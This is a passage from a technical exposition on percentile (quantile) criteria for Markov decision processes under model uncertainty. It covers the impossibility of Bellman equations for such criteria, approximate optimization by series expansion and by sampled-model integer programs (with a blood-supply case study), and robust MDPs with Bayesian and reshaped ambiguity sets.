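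The theorem assumes that $\phi$ is non-constant, law-invariant and monotone. Law-invariance means that $\phi$ depends only on the probability distribution of the return. Monotonicity means that if one return is at least as high as another under every model, its value under $\phi$ is at least as high too. VaR, CVaR, the entropic measure and the mean are all law-invariant and monotone.

Under these assumptions, the evaluation and optimization conditions are equivalent. For static models, the only risk measures that satisfy them are the worst case and the best case (formally, the essential infimum and the essential supremum). For resampled models, the only ones are these two and the mean. Replacing monotonicity with a form of continuity in the quantiles, which the worst and best cases lack, leaves only the mean for resampled models and no risk measure for static ones.

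Benyamine and colleagues also show that if the equations hold for every problem in the class, the objective and the operator must use the same risk measure. This rules out keeping the quantile as the objective and using another risk measure in the operator, as in the attempts to correct $\delta$ above.

Without a Bellman equation, the planner loses useful guarantees. When both conditions hold and adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to its value, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Value iteration and policy iteration then find it, with an error bound that shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ in each round. Individual problems can still have a valid equation for the quantile, as in the workshop example with $p$ fixed at 0.345. A problem can also lack a Bellman equation without being computationally hard. The problem with normal rewards has no Bellman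 equation of the usual kind, but a cone program solves it.

### How the proof works

The proof starts from one small MDP with a single action, so that evaluation and optimization coincide. The process moves from its starting state to a left branch with uncertain probability $Z$ and to a right branch otherwise. By choosing the rewards and later transitions, one can give the two branches any independent, bounded returns $X$ and $Y$ whose possible values form an interval. The Bellman equation at the starting state then requires

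$$\phi\big[\gamma(ZX + (1-Z)Y)\big] = \phi\big[\gamma(Z\,\phi[X] + (1-Z)\,\phi[Y])\big].$$

Special cases of this equation imply that $\phi$ leaves constants unchanged, that $\phi[cX] = c\,\phi[X]$ for $c \ge 0$, and that $\phi[X+Y] = \phi[X] + \phi[Y]$ for independent $X$ and $Y$. The equation and monotonicity together imply that $\phi[XY] = \phi[X]\,\phi[Y]$ for independent nonnegative variables.

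These requirements already rule out the familiar risk measures. The entropic measure fails the scaling rule, which is why its ranking of the workshop's policies depended on the units. CVaR fails the addition rule, since the two plants with independent failures had a CVaR of −30 each but −3.2 together. VaR fails the multiplication rule in the two-step problem.

The proof rules out less familiar measures using a 2024 theorem by Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz. By this theorem, any law-invariant, monotone measure that satisfies the addition rule and leaves constants unchanged is a weighted average of entropic measures $\mathrm{Ent}_\beta$. The parameter $\beta$ ranges from minus infinity (the best case) through zero (the mean) to plus infinity (the worst case).

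Multiplying the return by $c$ has the same effect on an entropic measure as multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ and then the result by $c$. The scaling rule therefore requires the weights to stay the same when $\beta$ is multiplied by any positive factor. If there were positive weight between $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the same weight would also lie between 3 and 6, between 9 and 18, and so on, and the total would be infinite. The weight can therefore lie only at the points that scaling does not move, which are 0 and $\pm\infty$, so $\phi$ must be a weighted average of the mean, the best case and the worst case.

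The multiplication rule excludes any mixture of two or more measures. For example, an even mixture of the mean and the worst case gives 0.25 for each of the uniform variables $X$ and $Y$, so the rule requires a value of 0.0625 for $XY$. But the mean of $XY$ is 0.25 and its worst case is 0, so the mixture gives 0.125. This leaves the three pure measures, and the loop example excludes the mean for static models.

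### Why memory helps

When transitions are uncertain, unlike when rewards are, a policy can improve the guaranteed level by remembering past states and actions and learning from them.

Suppose a robot is in a room with two doors, one of which is locked. Under the posterior, each door is equally likely to be the locked one. Trying the locked door takes one period and leaves the robot in the room. Getting out earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. For any $\delta$ below one half, the return level has to hold whichever door is locked.

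A stationary policy must use the same probabilities on every attempt, since the robot is always in the same state. If it always tries the left door, it may never get out, and the guaranteed level is 0. The best stationary policy tries each door with probability one half every time, which gives

$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.5} \approx 0.909.$$

This policy sometimes tries a locked door twice. A robot with memory can choose the first door at random and, if it is locked, take the other one. It gets out on the first attempt half the time and on the second attempt otherwise, so its level is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.9 = 0.95$ under either model. If the locked door were chosen again at random before each attempt, a failure would reveal nothing about which door to try next. Every policy would succeed with probability one half on each attempt and have a mean return of 0.909.

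The doors also show why the theorem needs a convex set of models. Suppose the left door opens with a fixed unknown probability $q$ on each attempt and the right door with probability $1-q$, where $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is $q = 1/2$. Memory is then useless, and the stationary random policy is the best worst-case policy, as the theory predicts, but it is not the best policy for the percentile criterion. With a uniform posterior on $q$ and $\delta = 0.2$, a robot that picks its first door at random and then alternates has a level of about 0.911, compared with 0.909 for the best stationary policy.

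In a batch setting, a policy with memory is a plan, made before deployment, for learning during deployment. The gain from memory can be much smaller than in the locked-door example. Steimle and colleagues restrict their search to policies based on the current state and period because history-dependent policies are harder to implement. This restriction is sensible for a hospital that wants to print its treatment rule on one page, but the best policy of this kind may guarantee less than the data would allow.

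### What remains possible

The theorem rules out dynamic programming only for values that depend on the state alone. Benyamine and colleagues suggest getting around it by adding information to the state. This already works for risk that comes from chance in a known model. A dynamic program for VaR can track the current risk level along with the state, and one for CVaR can track the reward collected so far. It is an open question whether something similar would work for quantiles over uncertain models. An obvious addition is the number of times each transition has occurred, which determines the posterior when the prior is a Dirichlet distribution. But with 64 states and two actions there are 8,192 such counts, and a table with an entry for every combination of their values would be far too large.

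Another option is to give up law-invariance and use a nested risk measure, which applies $\phi$ at every step and takes the result as the objective. This restores dynamic programming over the original states. In the two-step problem, 0.040 is then the correct value of the nested 0.2-quantile, but it is still not the 0.2-quantile of the return. A nested value can also depend on the order in which rewards arrive, as well as on the distribution of their total.

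Instead of dynamic programming, the planner can also use gradient methods to improve the whole-return objective directly, if it can estimate the gradient. The promised level then keeps its original meaning. However, the search usually covers only stationary policies, which may not include the best one, and it can stop at a local optimum, such as the policy in the two-stage example that always chooses R.

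## Optimizing the whole-return objective approximately

A planner can simplify the problem first instead of searching in small steps for the policy with the best quantile. Delage and Mannor simplify how the return depends on the transition probabilities. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, by Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, replaces the posterior with a finite list of models.

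### Expanding the return around the mean model

Suppose that the rewards are known and that each state-action pair has an independent Dirichlet posterior. For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $\hat P_\pi$ be the posterior mean of the transition matrix and $\Delta$ the difference between the true matrix and $\hat P_\pi$. The matrix inverse in the formula for the return then has a series expansion, the matrix version of a geometric series:

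$$(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = \hat G + \gamma\, \hat G \Delta \hat G + \gamma^2\, \hat G \Delta \hat G \Delta \hat G + \cdots, \qquad \hat G = (I - \gamma \hat P_\pi)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying by the rewards on the right and the starting distribution $d$ on the left gives the return. In the posterior mean of the return, the first-order term vanishes because $\Delta$ averages to zero. Stopping after the second-order term leaves

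$$F(\pi) = d^\top \hat v + \gamma^2\, d^\top \hat G\, Q\, \hat v.$$

The terms have the following meanings.

- $\hat v = \hat G r_\pi$ is the vector of state values under the mean model, so $d^\top \hat v$ is the return under that model.
- $\hat G_{ij}$ is the expected number of discounted visits to state $j$ when the process starts in state $i$.
- $M^{i,a}$ is the posterior covariance matrix of the transition probabilities for action $a$ in state $i$. It follows directly from the Dirichlet parameters.
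- $C^{(i)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid i)^2 M^{i,a}$ combines these matrices into one for state $i$ under the policy.
- $Q_{ij} = \sum_k C^{(i)}_{jk}\, \hat G_{ki}$ combines the covariances with the visits that later return to state $i$. Only covariances within a single state appear, because errors in different states are independent.

The correction for a state is large when the models that bring the process back to that state more often also lead to better successors. If the process can never return to a state, the correction is zero. In the two-step task from the previous section, $F$ therefore gives the exact mean of 0.25.

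The repeating state from the previous section, which earns 1 per step and continues with a probability $X$ that is uniform on $[0,1]$, shows the correction at work. With a discount factor of 0.5, its return under the mean model is 1.333. Here $\hat G$ and $\hat v$ are both $4/3$ and the variance of $X$ is $1/12$, so the correction is

$$0.5^2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^3 \cdot \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.049.$$

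The second-order estimate is 1.383, very close to the exact posterior mean of 1.386. With higher discount factors the approximation is much worse.

| Discount factor | Return at the mean model | Second-order estimate | Exact posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.333 | 1.383 | 1.386 |
| 0.9 | 1.818 | 2.224 | 2.558 |
| 0.99 | 1.980 | 2.614 | 4.652 |

According to Mannor and colleagues, the neglected terms shrink exponentially if the size of $\Delta$, measured by a matrix norm, is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. This limit is 1 for $\gamma = 0.5$ but only 0.11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a uniform posterior is an extreme case because it reflects no data. Still, when the planning horizon is long, the second-order formula is reliable only if the estimates are precise.

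### An objective without a confidence level

$F$ approximates the posterior mean and does not depend on $\delta$, so optimizing it gives the same policy whether the planner wants 60% or 99% certainty.

Maximizing $F$ can lead the planner away from the percentile solution. Suppose the alternative to the repeating state, again with a discount factor of 0.5, is worth exactly 1.35. The mean model values the repeating state at 1.333, so a planner who uses it takes the alternative. A planner who maximizes $F$ values the repeating state at 1.383 and chooses it, although it has a 52% posterior probability of being worth less than 1.35. The percentile criterion favors the alternative at any $\delta$ up to one half. The correction raises the estimate because the return is convex in $X$, so the good models raise the mean by more than the bad ones lower it, but this does not raise a low quantile.

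In the workshop, $F$ is 50.1 for "replace when worn" and 48.0 for "never replace". Both values are close to the exact posterior means, so the approximation works well. But "never replace" is better under the percentile criterion whenever $\delta$ is below about 0.36. At $\delta = 0.1$, "replace when worn", which has the higher $F$, has a level of 28.9, compared with 39.5 for "never replace".

The correction in $F$ is the Bayesian counterpart of the bias that Mannor and colleagues found to be much smaller than the standard deviation. The percentile criterion is mainly meant to account for the spread, which $F$ leaves out.

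### Why a bound on the percentile still follows

Delage and Mannor nevertheless proved a guarantee for the policy that maximizes $F$. Let $N^*$ be the smallest number of transitions observed for any state-action pair. For $\delta$ up to 0.5, the policy's level falls short of the best possible level by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}$.

One can see where a bound of this form comes from by using Chebyshev's inequality in its one-sided version. If a policy's return has posterior mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

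$$m - \kappa s \;\le\; \mathrm{VaR}_\delta \;\le\; m + \frac{s}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}.$$

This $\kappa$ is the multiplier that appeared earlier for rewards with a known mean and covariance. The quantile can't be far from the mean when $s$ is small, so a policy with the best mean has nearly the best quantile. Its quantile falls short of the best by at most $\kappa s_1 + s_2/\kappa$, where $s_1$ is the standard deviation for the policy with the best mean and $s_2$ is the standard deviation for the policy with the best quantile. Both standard deviations shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N^*}$ or faster, and $\kappa$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ for small $\delta$. Using $F$ in place of the exact mean adds an error that shrinks more quickly.

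The guarantee is weak when there is little data. In the workshop at $\delta = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is 3, and the posterior standard deviations are about 16 for "replace when worn" and 7.6 for "never replace". The inequality allows a loss of about 50, while the actual loss is 10.6. It guarantees a level of only about 2 for "replace when worn".

Halving $\delta$ requires twice as much data for the same bound. A single rarely sampled state-action pair can also make the bound too loose to be useful, even if good policies never use that pair. If the log contains no example of some action in some state, $N^*$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

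The bound also gives no reason to optimize $F$ instead of planning with the mean model. The two objectives differ by order $1/N^*$, which is negligible next to $1/\sqrt{\delta N^*}$ when there is plenty of data. Planning with the mean model therefore has a guarantee of the same order and is a much easier problem.

$F$ is hard to maximize because it is not concave. Using occupancies as the variables would make its first term linear, but its second term multiplies several quantities that all depend on the policy. Calculating $F$ for a given policy takes one matrix inversion and a few multiplications. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, Delage and Mannor found that global optimization techniques gave useful solutions in practice.

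To account for the spread of returns, a planner could maximize the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, as in the problem with normal rewards. Mannor and colleagues derived approximations for both the bias and the variance, and suggested using them to build confidence intervals. In the workshop, using the exact means and standard deviations with the normal multiplier of 1.28 gives levels of about 29.6 for replacement and 38.4 for "never replace". Both are close to the exact levels, and maximizing this objective gives the right policy. However, the objective is still hard to optimize, and the level is reliable only if the returns are close to normal.

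### Searching over a finite list of models

Sampling avoids any assumption about the shape of the return's distribution. The planner draws $n$ complete models from the posterior and requires the policy to reach the required return level in all but a fraction $\delta$ of them. The models can also come from other sources. In medicine, for instance, several published tools may give different transition probabilities for the same disease, and each tool supplies one model.

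Meraklı and Küçükyavuz write the problem in terms of costs. In terms of returns, with $p_k$ the probability of model $k$ (or $1/n$ for a random sample), their program for deterministic policies is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & y \\
\text{subject to}\quad & y \le \sum_s d(s)\, v_k(s) + M z_k && \text{for every } k, \\
& \sum_k p_k z_k \le \delta, \\
& v_k(s) \le r_k(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_k(s' \mid s,a)\, v_k(s') + M_k(s)\,\big(1 - \pi(a \mid s)\big) && \text{for every } k, s, a, \\
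& \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \in \{0,1\}, \qquad z_k \in \{0,1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The variable $z_k$ is 1 if model $k$ is allowed to miss the target. The large constant $M$ switches off the first constraint for that model, and the second constraint limits the total probability of such models to $\delta$. The third is the Bellman inequality from Steimle and colleagues, with an infinite horizon. The policy variables have no index $k$, so the planner must use the same policy in every model. Rewards and transitions can both vary from model to model, with any correlation between them.

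Allowing randomized policies makes the program nonconvex again, and most solvers can then only promise a local optimum.

Before solving the program, Meraklı and Küçükyavuz find the highest and lowest returns any policy can reach in each model separately. The $\delta$-quantile of the highest returns is an upper bound $U$ on the best level, and the $\delta$-quantile of the lowest returns is a lower bound $L$. If a model's highest return is below $L$, no policy can reach the target there, so the planner can set $z_k = 1$. If its lowest return is above $U$, every policy reaches the target, so the planner can set $z_k = 0$. In the workshop at $\delta = 0.1$, $U$ is 39.5, and both policies exceed it whenever $p$ is below about 0.28, so about three quarters of the sampled models would need no yes-or-no variable. The same calculations give much smaller values for the large constants, which tightens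 the solver's bounds.

### Blood supplies in a slow disaster

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz tested the method on a blood center that supports relief operations during a war, famine or other slow-onset disaster. The state is the stock of blood packs at the start of the week, in batches of ten. The center can send out collection vehicles, each bringing in 20 extra packs at a cost. It also pays for storage, shortages and the disposal of expired packs. The planner does not know the weekly demand rate (between 30 and 130 packs), the rate of donations (between 20 and 80) or the remaining shelf life (between one and six weeks). Each sampled model uses values for all three drawn uniformly from these ranges.

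The problems had 6, 11 or 16 states, 3, 4 or 5 actions, and between 50 and 1,000 models. Five random instances of each combination gave 225 in total. The discount factor was 0.99, and the solver had one hour for each instance. At $\delta = 0.05$, it solved 60 instances without the preparatory steps and 146 with them. The average time with preparation was about 25 minutes, including runs that reached the one-hour limit.

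| Models | States | Actions | Average time (seconds) | Unsolved instances of 5 | Average remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 16 | 5 | 2,883 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 3 | 74 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 3,600 | 5 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5 | 3,600 | 5 | 6.3% |

The gap is the difference between the best policy found and the solver's bound on what any policy could achieve. The number of actions affects the solving time at least as much as the number of models. These problems are small by the standards of reinforcement learning, and for the smallest of them, enumerating the deterministic policies would work better than integer programming. With six states and five actions, there are only 15,625 such policies. Evaluating them all on 1,000 models would mean solving about 16 million tiny linear systems, which would take a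 computer well under an hour, whereas the solver did not solve the problem in an hour. Enumeration is impractical with 16 states and five actions, because there are 153 billion policies.

The problem can be difficult even without the quantile. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz also tested Steimle and colleagues' problem, which maximizes the average return over the models and has no variables $z_k$. With 50 models, 16 states and three actions, the solver finished all five quantile problems in an average of 48 seconds but none of the five average-return problems within an hour. The preparatory steps and good starting policy used for the quantile problems may explain part of this difference, but it is consistent with the hardness of the average-return problem described in the previous section.

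### What the quantile policy gained

The plug-in policy, here based on the average parameters, took at most 15 seconds to compute. The quantile policy lowered the cost level the center could promise with 95% probability by an average of 3.8% compared with the plug-in policy, and by 22.9% in the most favorable group of instances. The average saving was also 3.8% at 90% probability, and the saving was 2.3% when the level had to hold in every sampled model.

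The advantage over the policy with the best average cost was smaller. At the 95% level it averaged 2.4% for problems with 50 or 100 models and 1.3% for those with 250 or 500. The 1.3% figure may be too low because the solver often stopped early, and in some of the largest problems the quantile policy it returned at the 90% level was worse than the average-cost policy. Still, these results give some support for optimizing $F$, which is meant to improve the same average, because a planner who optimized the mean accurately in this application would have given up little at the 95% level.

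The study includes no direct comparison with a standard robust MDP, but one of its heuristics is similar. It solves each model separately and discards the least favorable ones up to a total probability of $\delta$. It then plans against an adversary who can pick a different remaining model for each state and action at every step. At the 95% level, the resulting policies were on average 3.9% worse than the best ones found, about the same as the plug-in policies, and the heuristic sometimes took more than an hour. It did better than plug-in planning only when the level had to hold in every model, with an average loss of 1.7% against 2.3%. In this problem, planning against an adversary who keeps switching models was apparently a poor substitute for optimizing the quantile.

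Meraklı and Küçükyavuz used knowledge of the application to speed up the search, requiring that the center never send more vehicles when it has more stock. This cut the average time at the 95% level to under 11 minutes, and in almost every instance the policy was at least as good as the best one from the unrestricted search.

One instance with five equally likely models shows how the policy changes with $\delta$. If the level must hold in all five models, the center sends four vehicles when the stock falls to 10 packs and three when it is between 10 and 20. If the level only has to hold in three of the five, the center sends three vehicles only when the stock is empty, one for stocks up to 20, and none above that. The plug-in and average-cost policies lie between these two.

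Where the solver finished, randomized policies lowered the promised cost by at most 0.65%, although the bounds for some instances allow a larger reduction. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz still recommend deterministic policies for relief work, because ordering blood at random is hard to justify during a shortage.

The study assumed ranges for demand, donations and shelf life instead of fitting a posterior to records from a real center. It also tested the policies on the same models it used to choose them. The percentages therefore measure how well the program solves the sampled problem, and the gain on new models could be smaller.

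### Error from a finite sample

Even an exact solution of the program is exact only for the sampled models. For a policy fixed in advance, with 50 models and $\delta = 0.05$, the planner can disregard the two models with the lowest returns and promise the third-lowest return. The true posterior probability of falling below that level varies with the sample. It averages 5.9%, and in 95% of samples it lies between about 1.3% and 13.7%. With 1,000 models, the range narrows to between 3.8% and 6.5%.

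Choosing a policy makes the error worse because of the optimizer's curse. For 16 states, five actions and 1,000 models, a standard worst-case calculation covering every policy at once ensures with 95% confidence that no policy's true failure probability is more than 12 percentage points above its failure rate in the sample. Reducing this margin to 2 points would take about 36,000 models, far more than the solver could handle. The calculation is pessimistic because many of the 153 billion policies are nearly identical, but it shows why a small sample is not enough to certify a 5% failure probability for a policy chosen from so many.

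Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a similar concern about worst-case planning on sampled models. Bertuccelli and colleagues argued in 2012 that such a sample has to be very large to represent the posterior adequately. They proposed instead using a small number of models placed around the posterior mean, at distances that grow with the posterior variance. This describes the spread with fewer models, but the fraction of them under which a policy misses its target does not estimate the policy's failure probability.

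After choosing a policy, the planner can at least correct the return level computed by the program by evaluating the policy on a fresh sample of models. Each evaluation requires solving only one linear system, so a sample of 100,000 models is practical for problems of this size. The quantile of the returns in the fresh sample doesn't have the bias introduced by the search. If it is much lower than the program's level, the policy is overfitted to the original sample, and the planner can solve the program again with more models.

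## Guaranteeing a level with robust MDPs

Solvers often failed to finish the integer programs of the previous section on problems with as few as 16 states and five actions. Robust MDPs scale to larger problems because the planner decides in advance which models to guard against, and so doesn't have to search for models to disregard. The guaranteed level is the worst-case return over the chosen models. This level is valid but usually pessimistic, and much of the research on these methods is about raising it.

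### From a set of models to a promised level

Suppose an ambiguity set $\hat{\mathcal{P}}$ contains the true model with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. The planner computes

$$\hat\rho = \max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \hat{\mathcal{P}}} \rho(\pi, P)$$

and adopts the policy $\hat\pi$ that attains the maximum. As with the frequentist confidence regions earlier, the return can fall below $\hat\rho$ only if the set misses the true model, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Here, however, only the model is random, because the planner already knows the set, the policy and the level. Behzadian and colleagues prove the result for ambiguity sets of any shape.

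With the right set of models, worst-case planning achieves the best level possible under the percentile criterion. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under that criterion and $y^*$ its level. The models under which $\pi^*$ returns at least $y^*$ have a total probability of at least $1-\delta$, and worst-case planning over exactly those models yields $y^*$. But finding this set requires solving the percentile problem, and worst-case planning over an arbitrary set is NP-hard, so in practice planners use sets with a simpler structure.

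### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman operator

The ambiguity set is usually assumed to be rectangular. The planner specifies a set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions for each state-action pair, and the ambiguity set contains every combination of one distribution from each $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. The adversary's choice for one pair therefore does not restrict its choice for another.

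This assumption can make the guaranteed level much too low, as it does for the robot in the room with two doors. Exactly one door is locked, so there are two models, and they don't form a rectangular set because the state of one door determines the state of the other. The smallest rectangular set that contains both models also contains one in which both doors are locked. The robot never gets out in that model, so the guaranteed level is 0, although a policy with memory guarantees 0.95 in the two original models.

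In return, the planner regains a Bellman equation. The robust Bellman operator is

$$(\mathfrak{L} v)(s) = \max_{a} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big].$$

The adversary's choice at one state-action pair doesn't limit its choices at others, so it can minimize at each pair separately. Each update multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, as in an ordinary MDP. Garud Iyengar showed in *Robust dynamic programming* (2005) that the optimality of deterministic policies and policy iteration also carry over. He warned that the independence assumption is not always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon, but found that it does little harm when the planner considers only stationary policies. An adversary who can change the probabilities between visits gains nothing against a stationary policy, because the worst choice for a state is the same each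 time.

The inner minimization is easy to solve for many sets. A common choice is the set of all distributions whose $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) from a central estimate $\bar p$ is at most $\psi$. The adversary moves up to $\psi/2$ of probability to the successor with the lowest value, taking it first from the successors with the highest values. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) developed fast updates for robust MDPs, which Behzadian and colleagues cite as a reason to prefer $L_1$ sets to sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

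In the workshop, the wear probability is within 0.14 of its posterior mean of 0.227 with 90% probability. The adversary picks the top of this range, 0.367, and the robust policy is "never replace", with a guaranteed level of 38.6. This is lower than the exact level of 39.5 because the range is centered on the mean. It excludes some very low wear probabilities, which would not harm the owner, so it must include more high ones to reach 90%.

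### Dividing the failure probability among the pairs

The workshop has only one uncertain state-action pair. With many pairs, the planner needs all the sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ to contain the true probabilities at once. The standard method uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the planner gives each pair a failure probability of $\delta/(SA)$. For 20 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.05$, this leaves

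$$\frac{0.05}{20 \cdot 4} = 0.000625$$

for each pair, so each set must contain the true distribution with a probability of 99.9375%.

If the errors at different pairs are independent, an exact calculation allows 0.00064 per pair, barely more than the union bound's 0.000625. The robust plan is too conservative because it guards against the worst case at every pair simultaneously. Suppose a policy's return is the sum of 20 independent normal contributions, one from each state, with a standard deviation of 1 each. Its 5% level is $1.64\sqrt{20} \approx 7.4$ below the mean. A robust planner who allows 0.000625 per pair subtracts 3.23 from each contribution, or about 65 in total. The true margin grows with the square root of the number of states, while the robust margin grows slightly faster than the number of states.

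In the Bayesian setting, dividing $\delta$ by 20 instead of 80 is enough. Once the data are observed, the robust policy is known and uses one action in each state, so its level depends only on those 20 state-action pairs. Dividing by 20 raises the allowance to 0.0025 and lowers the multiplier from 3.23 to 2.81. A frequentist can't do this, because the same random data that produce the errors also determine which actions the policy uses.

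Small allowances also make sampling expensive. On average, it takes 1,600 posterior samples to get a single one beyond the 0.000625 quantile.

### Credible sets and confidence sets

Russel and Petrik construct Bayesian sets, or credible sets, by sampling. For each state-action pair, the planner draws many distributions from the posterior and uses their mean as the center. The radius is the smallest $L_1$ distance from the center that covers all but a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the samples. This works with any posterior the planner can sample from, including hierarchical ones. They had already argued for Bayesian sets in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018).

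The standard frequentist set uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded observations can stray from its true mean. With $n$ observations of a pair, the radius is

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

The factor $2^S$ comes from applying the inequality to every subset of successor states. It makes the number of observations needed for each pair grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. In the problem with 20 states and 4 actions, 100 observations of a pair give a radius of 0.65, and reducing the radius to 0.1 requires more than 4,200. If the planner knows in advance how the states rank by value, $S$ can replace $2^S$, which reduces the radius at 100 observations to 0.46.

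This inequality is also loose in small problems. In the workshop, where only one pair is uncertain, it gives a level of 34.5, compared with 38.8 for the exact frequentist limit and 38.6 for the credible set. The level it guarantees the owner is about 4 lower because the inequality must hold for every possible distribution.

### Containing the model is sufficient but not necessary

In the two-step task, whose return is $XY$ with independent uniform $X$ and $Y$, the guaranteed level can hold even when the set misses the true model. At $\delta = 0.2$, the union bound allows each step a failure probability of 0.1. The set therefore contains the models in which $X$ and $Y$ are both at least 0.1, and the guaranteed return is $0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.01$. The true model falls outside this set with probability 19%, but the return falls below 0.01 with probability only 5.6%, because a high value of one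 factor often makes up for a low value of the other. The exact 20% level is 0.050.

Russel and Petrik identify a weaker requirement. Let $\hat v$ be the robust value function for a policy $\pi$, and let $p^*_{s,a}$ be the true next-state distribution. With known rewards that don't depend on the next state, the robust value is a valid lower bound if, in every state $s$ with $a = \pi(s)$,

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} p^\top \hat v \;\le\; (p^*_{s,a})^\top \hat v.$$

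To see why, let $v$ be the true value function. The condition means that a robust update of $\hat v$ is at most the true update of $\hat v$, so $\hat v - v \le \gamma P_\pi(\hat v - v)$. Applying this inequality $n$ times gives $\hat v - v \le \gamma^n P_\pi^n(\hat v - v)$. The right-hand side goes to zero as $n$ grows, so $\hat v \le v$.

If the set contains $p^*_{s,a}$, the condition holds for every value function and every policy. But the planner needs the condition only for the value function of the policy that will be used, and this function is a known vector once the data have been collected.

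For one known vector $v$, the planner can calculate the lower quantile $g$ of $p^\top v$ at the level $\delta/(SA)$ from posterior samples. The distributions with $p^\top v \le g$ form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. An ambiguity set satisfies the condition with the required probability exactly when it contains at least one of these distributions. A set with a single pessimistic distribution from the half-space is therefore enough, even though that distribution is almost certainly not the true one.

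The difficulty is that $\hat v$ depends on the ambiguity set, while the best set depends on $\hat v$. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), deals with this by alternating between the two:

1. Start a list with one guess at the value function.
2. For each pair, find the smallest $L_1$ ball that touches the half-space of every value function on the list.
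3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls to get a new policy and value function.
4. If every ball also touches the half-space of the new value function, stop. Otherwise, add the new function to the list and return to step 2.

If the algorithm stops, its level is valid with probability $1-\delta$. It may never stop, in which case the planner can use credible sets for the pairs that still fail the test. A single set that is ideal for all value functions would make the loop unnecessary, but Russel and Petrik note that such a set exists only if VaR satisfies a convexity condition, which fails for many posteriors. Lobo, Zick and colleagues later put the quantile directly into the Bellman operator instead of using explicit sets.

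RSVF still divides $\delta$ among the pairs and lets the adversary choose separately at each one. In the two-step task with 0.1 for each step, it would guarantee the same 0.01 as before.

### The span bound and reshaped sets

Behzadian and colleagues keep the requirement that the set contain the model, but change the set's shape. Let $\hat z_{s,a}$ be the vector whose entry for each successor is the reward for that transition plus the successor's discounted robust value. The span of $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ along this vector is the difference between the highest and lowest expected values that the set allows:

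$$\beta_{s,a} = \max_{p_1, p_2 \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} (p_1 - p_2)^\top \hat z_{s,a}.$$

For $\delta$ below one half, they prove that the robust level is close to the best possible level $y^*$ if every span is small:

$$0 \;\le\; y^* - \hat\rho \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\,\beta_{s,a}.$$

If the true model is in the set, the value of one step under it can exceed the value the robust planner assumes by at most the largest span. Summing these differences over a discounted infinite future gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, no policy returns more than $\hat\rho$ plus the bound. If $y^*$ were higher than that, the optimal policy would also exceed this limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is impossible when $\delta$ is below one half, because the two events exclude each other and their probabilities would add up to more than one.

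The bound is a very loose estimate of the actual loss. In the workshop, the span is about 4.7, which the discount factor scales up to 47, whereas the owner's loss from using the credible set is only 0.9. The bound is mainly useful for showing that a large set causes little loss if it extends only in directions that barely affect the value.

The algorithm gives each successor state a weight and measures distance with a weighted norm, either $\sum_i w_i |p_i - \bar p_i|$ (weighted $L_1$) or $\max_i w_i |p_i - \bar p_i|$ (weighted $L_\infty$). A high weight restricts how far the adversary can change that successor's probability. The planner proceeds as follows:

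1. Solve the MDP at the posterior mean and calculate the vector $z$ from its values.
2. Find the radius that an unweighted set would need.
3. Choose weights that minimize an upper bound on the span at that radius. For $L_1$ sets the weights are proportional to $|z_i - \lambda|$, and for $L_\infty$ sets to $|z_i - \lambda|^{1/3}$, where $\lambda$ is a reference value. The squares of the weights must sum to one.
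4. Recalculate the radius so that the weighted set contains the model with the required probability.

The last step keeps the level valid, but the set may not be the best one. Step 1 uses the mean model's values instead of the robust values, and step 3 doesn't account for how the new weights will change the radius.

### A worked example with one uncertain step

Behzadian and colleagues illustrate reshaping with a process that moves once from a starting state to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) and $\delta = 0.2$. The return is $0.25 - 1.25\,p_3$, so only the probability of the bad outcome matters. Under the posterior, $p_3$ has a Beta(1, 20) distribution, for which $\Pr[p_3 > x] = (1-x)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives $x \approx 0.077$, and the exact 20% level is

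$$0.25 - 1.25 \cdot 0.077 \approx 0.153.$$

The table compares published levels with levels calculated directly from the posterior.

| Ambiguity set | Published level | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted $L_1$ ball | −0.06 and 0.025 | About 0 |
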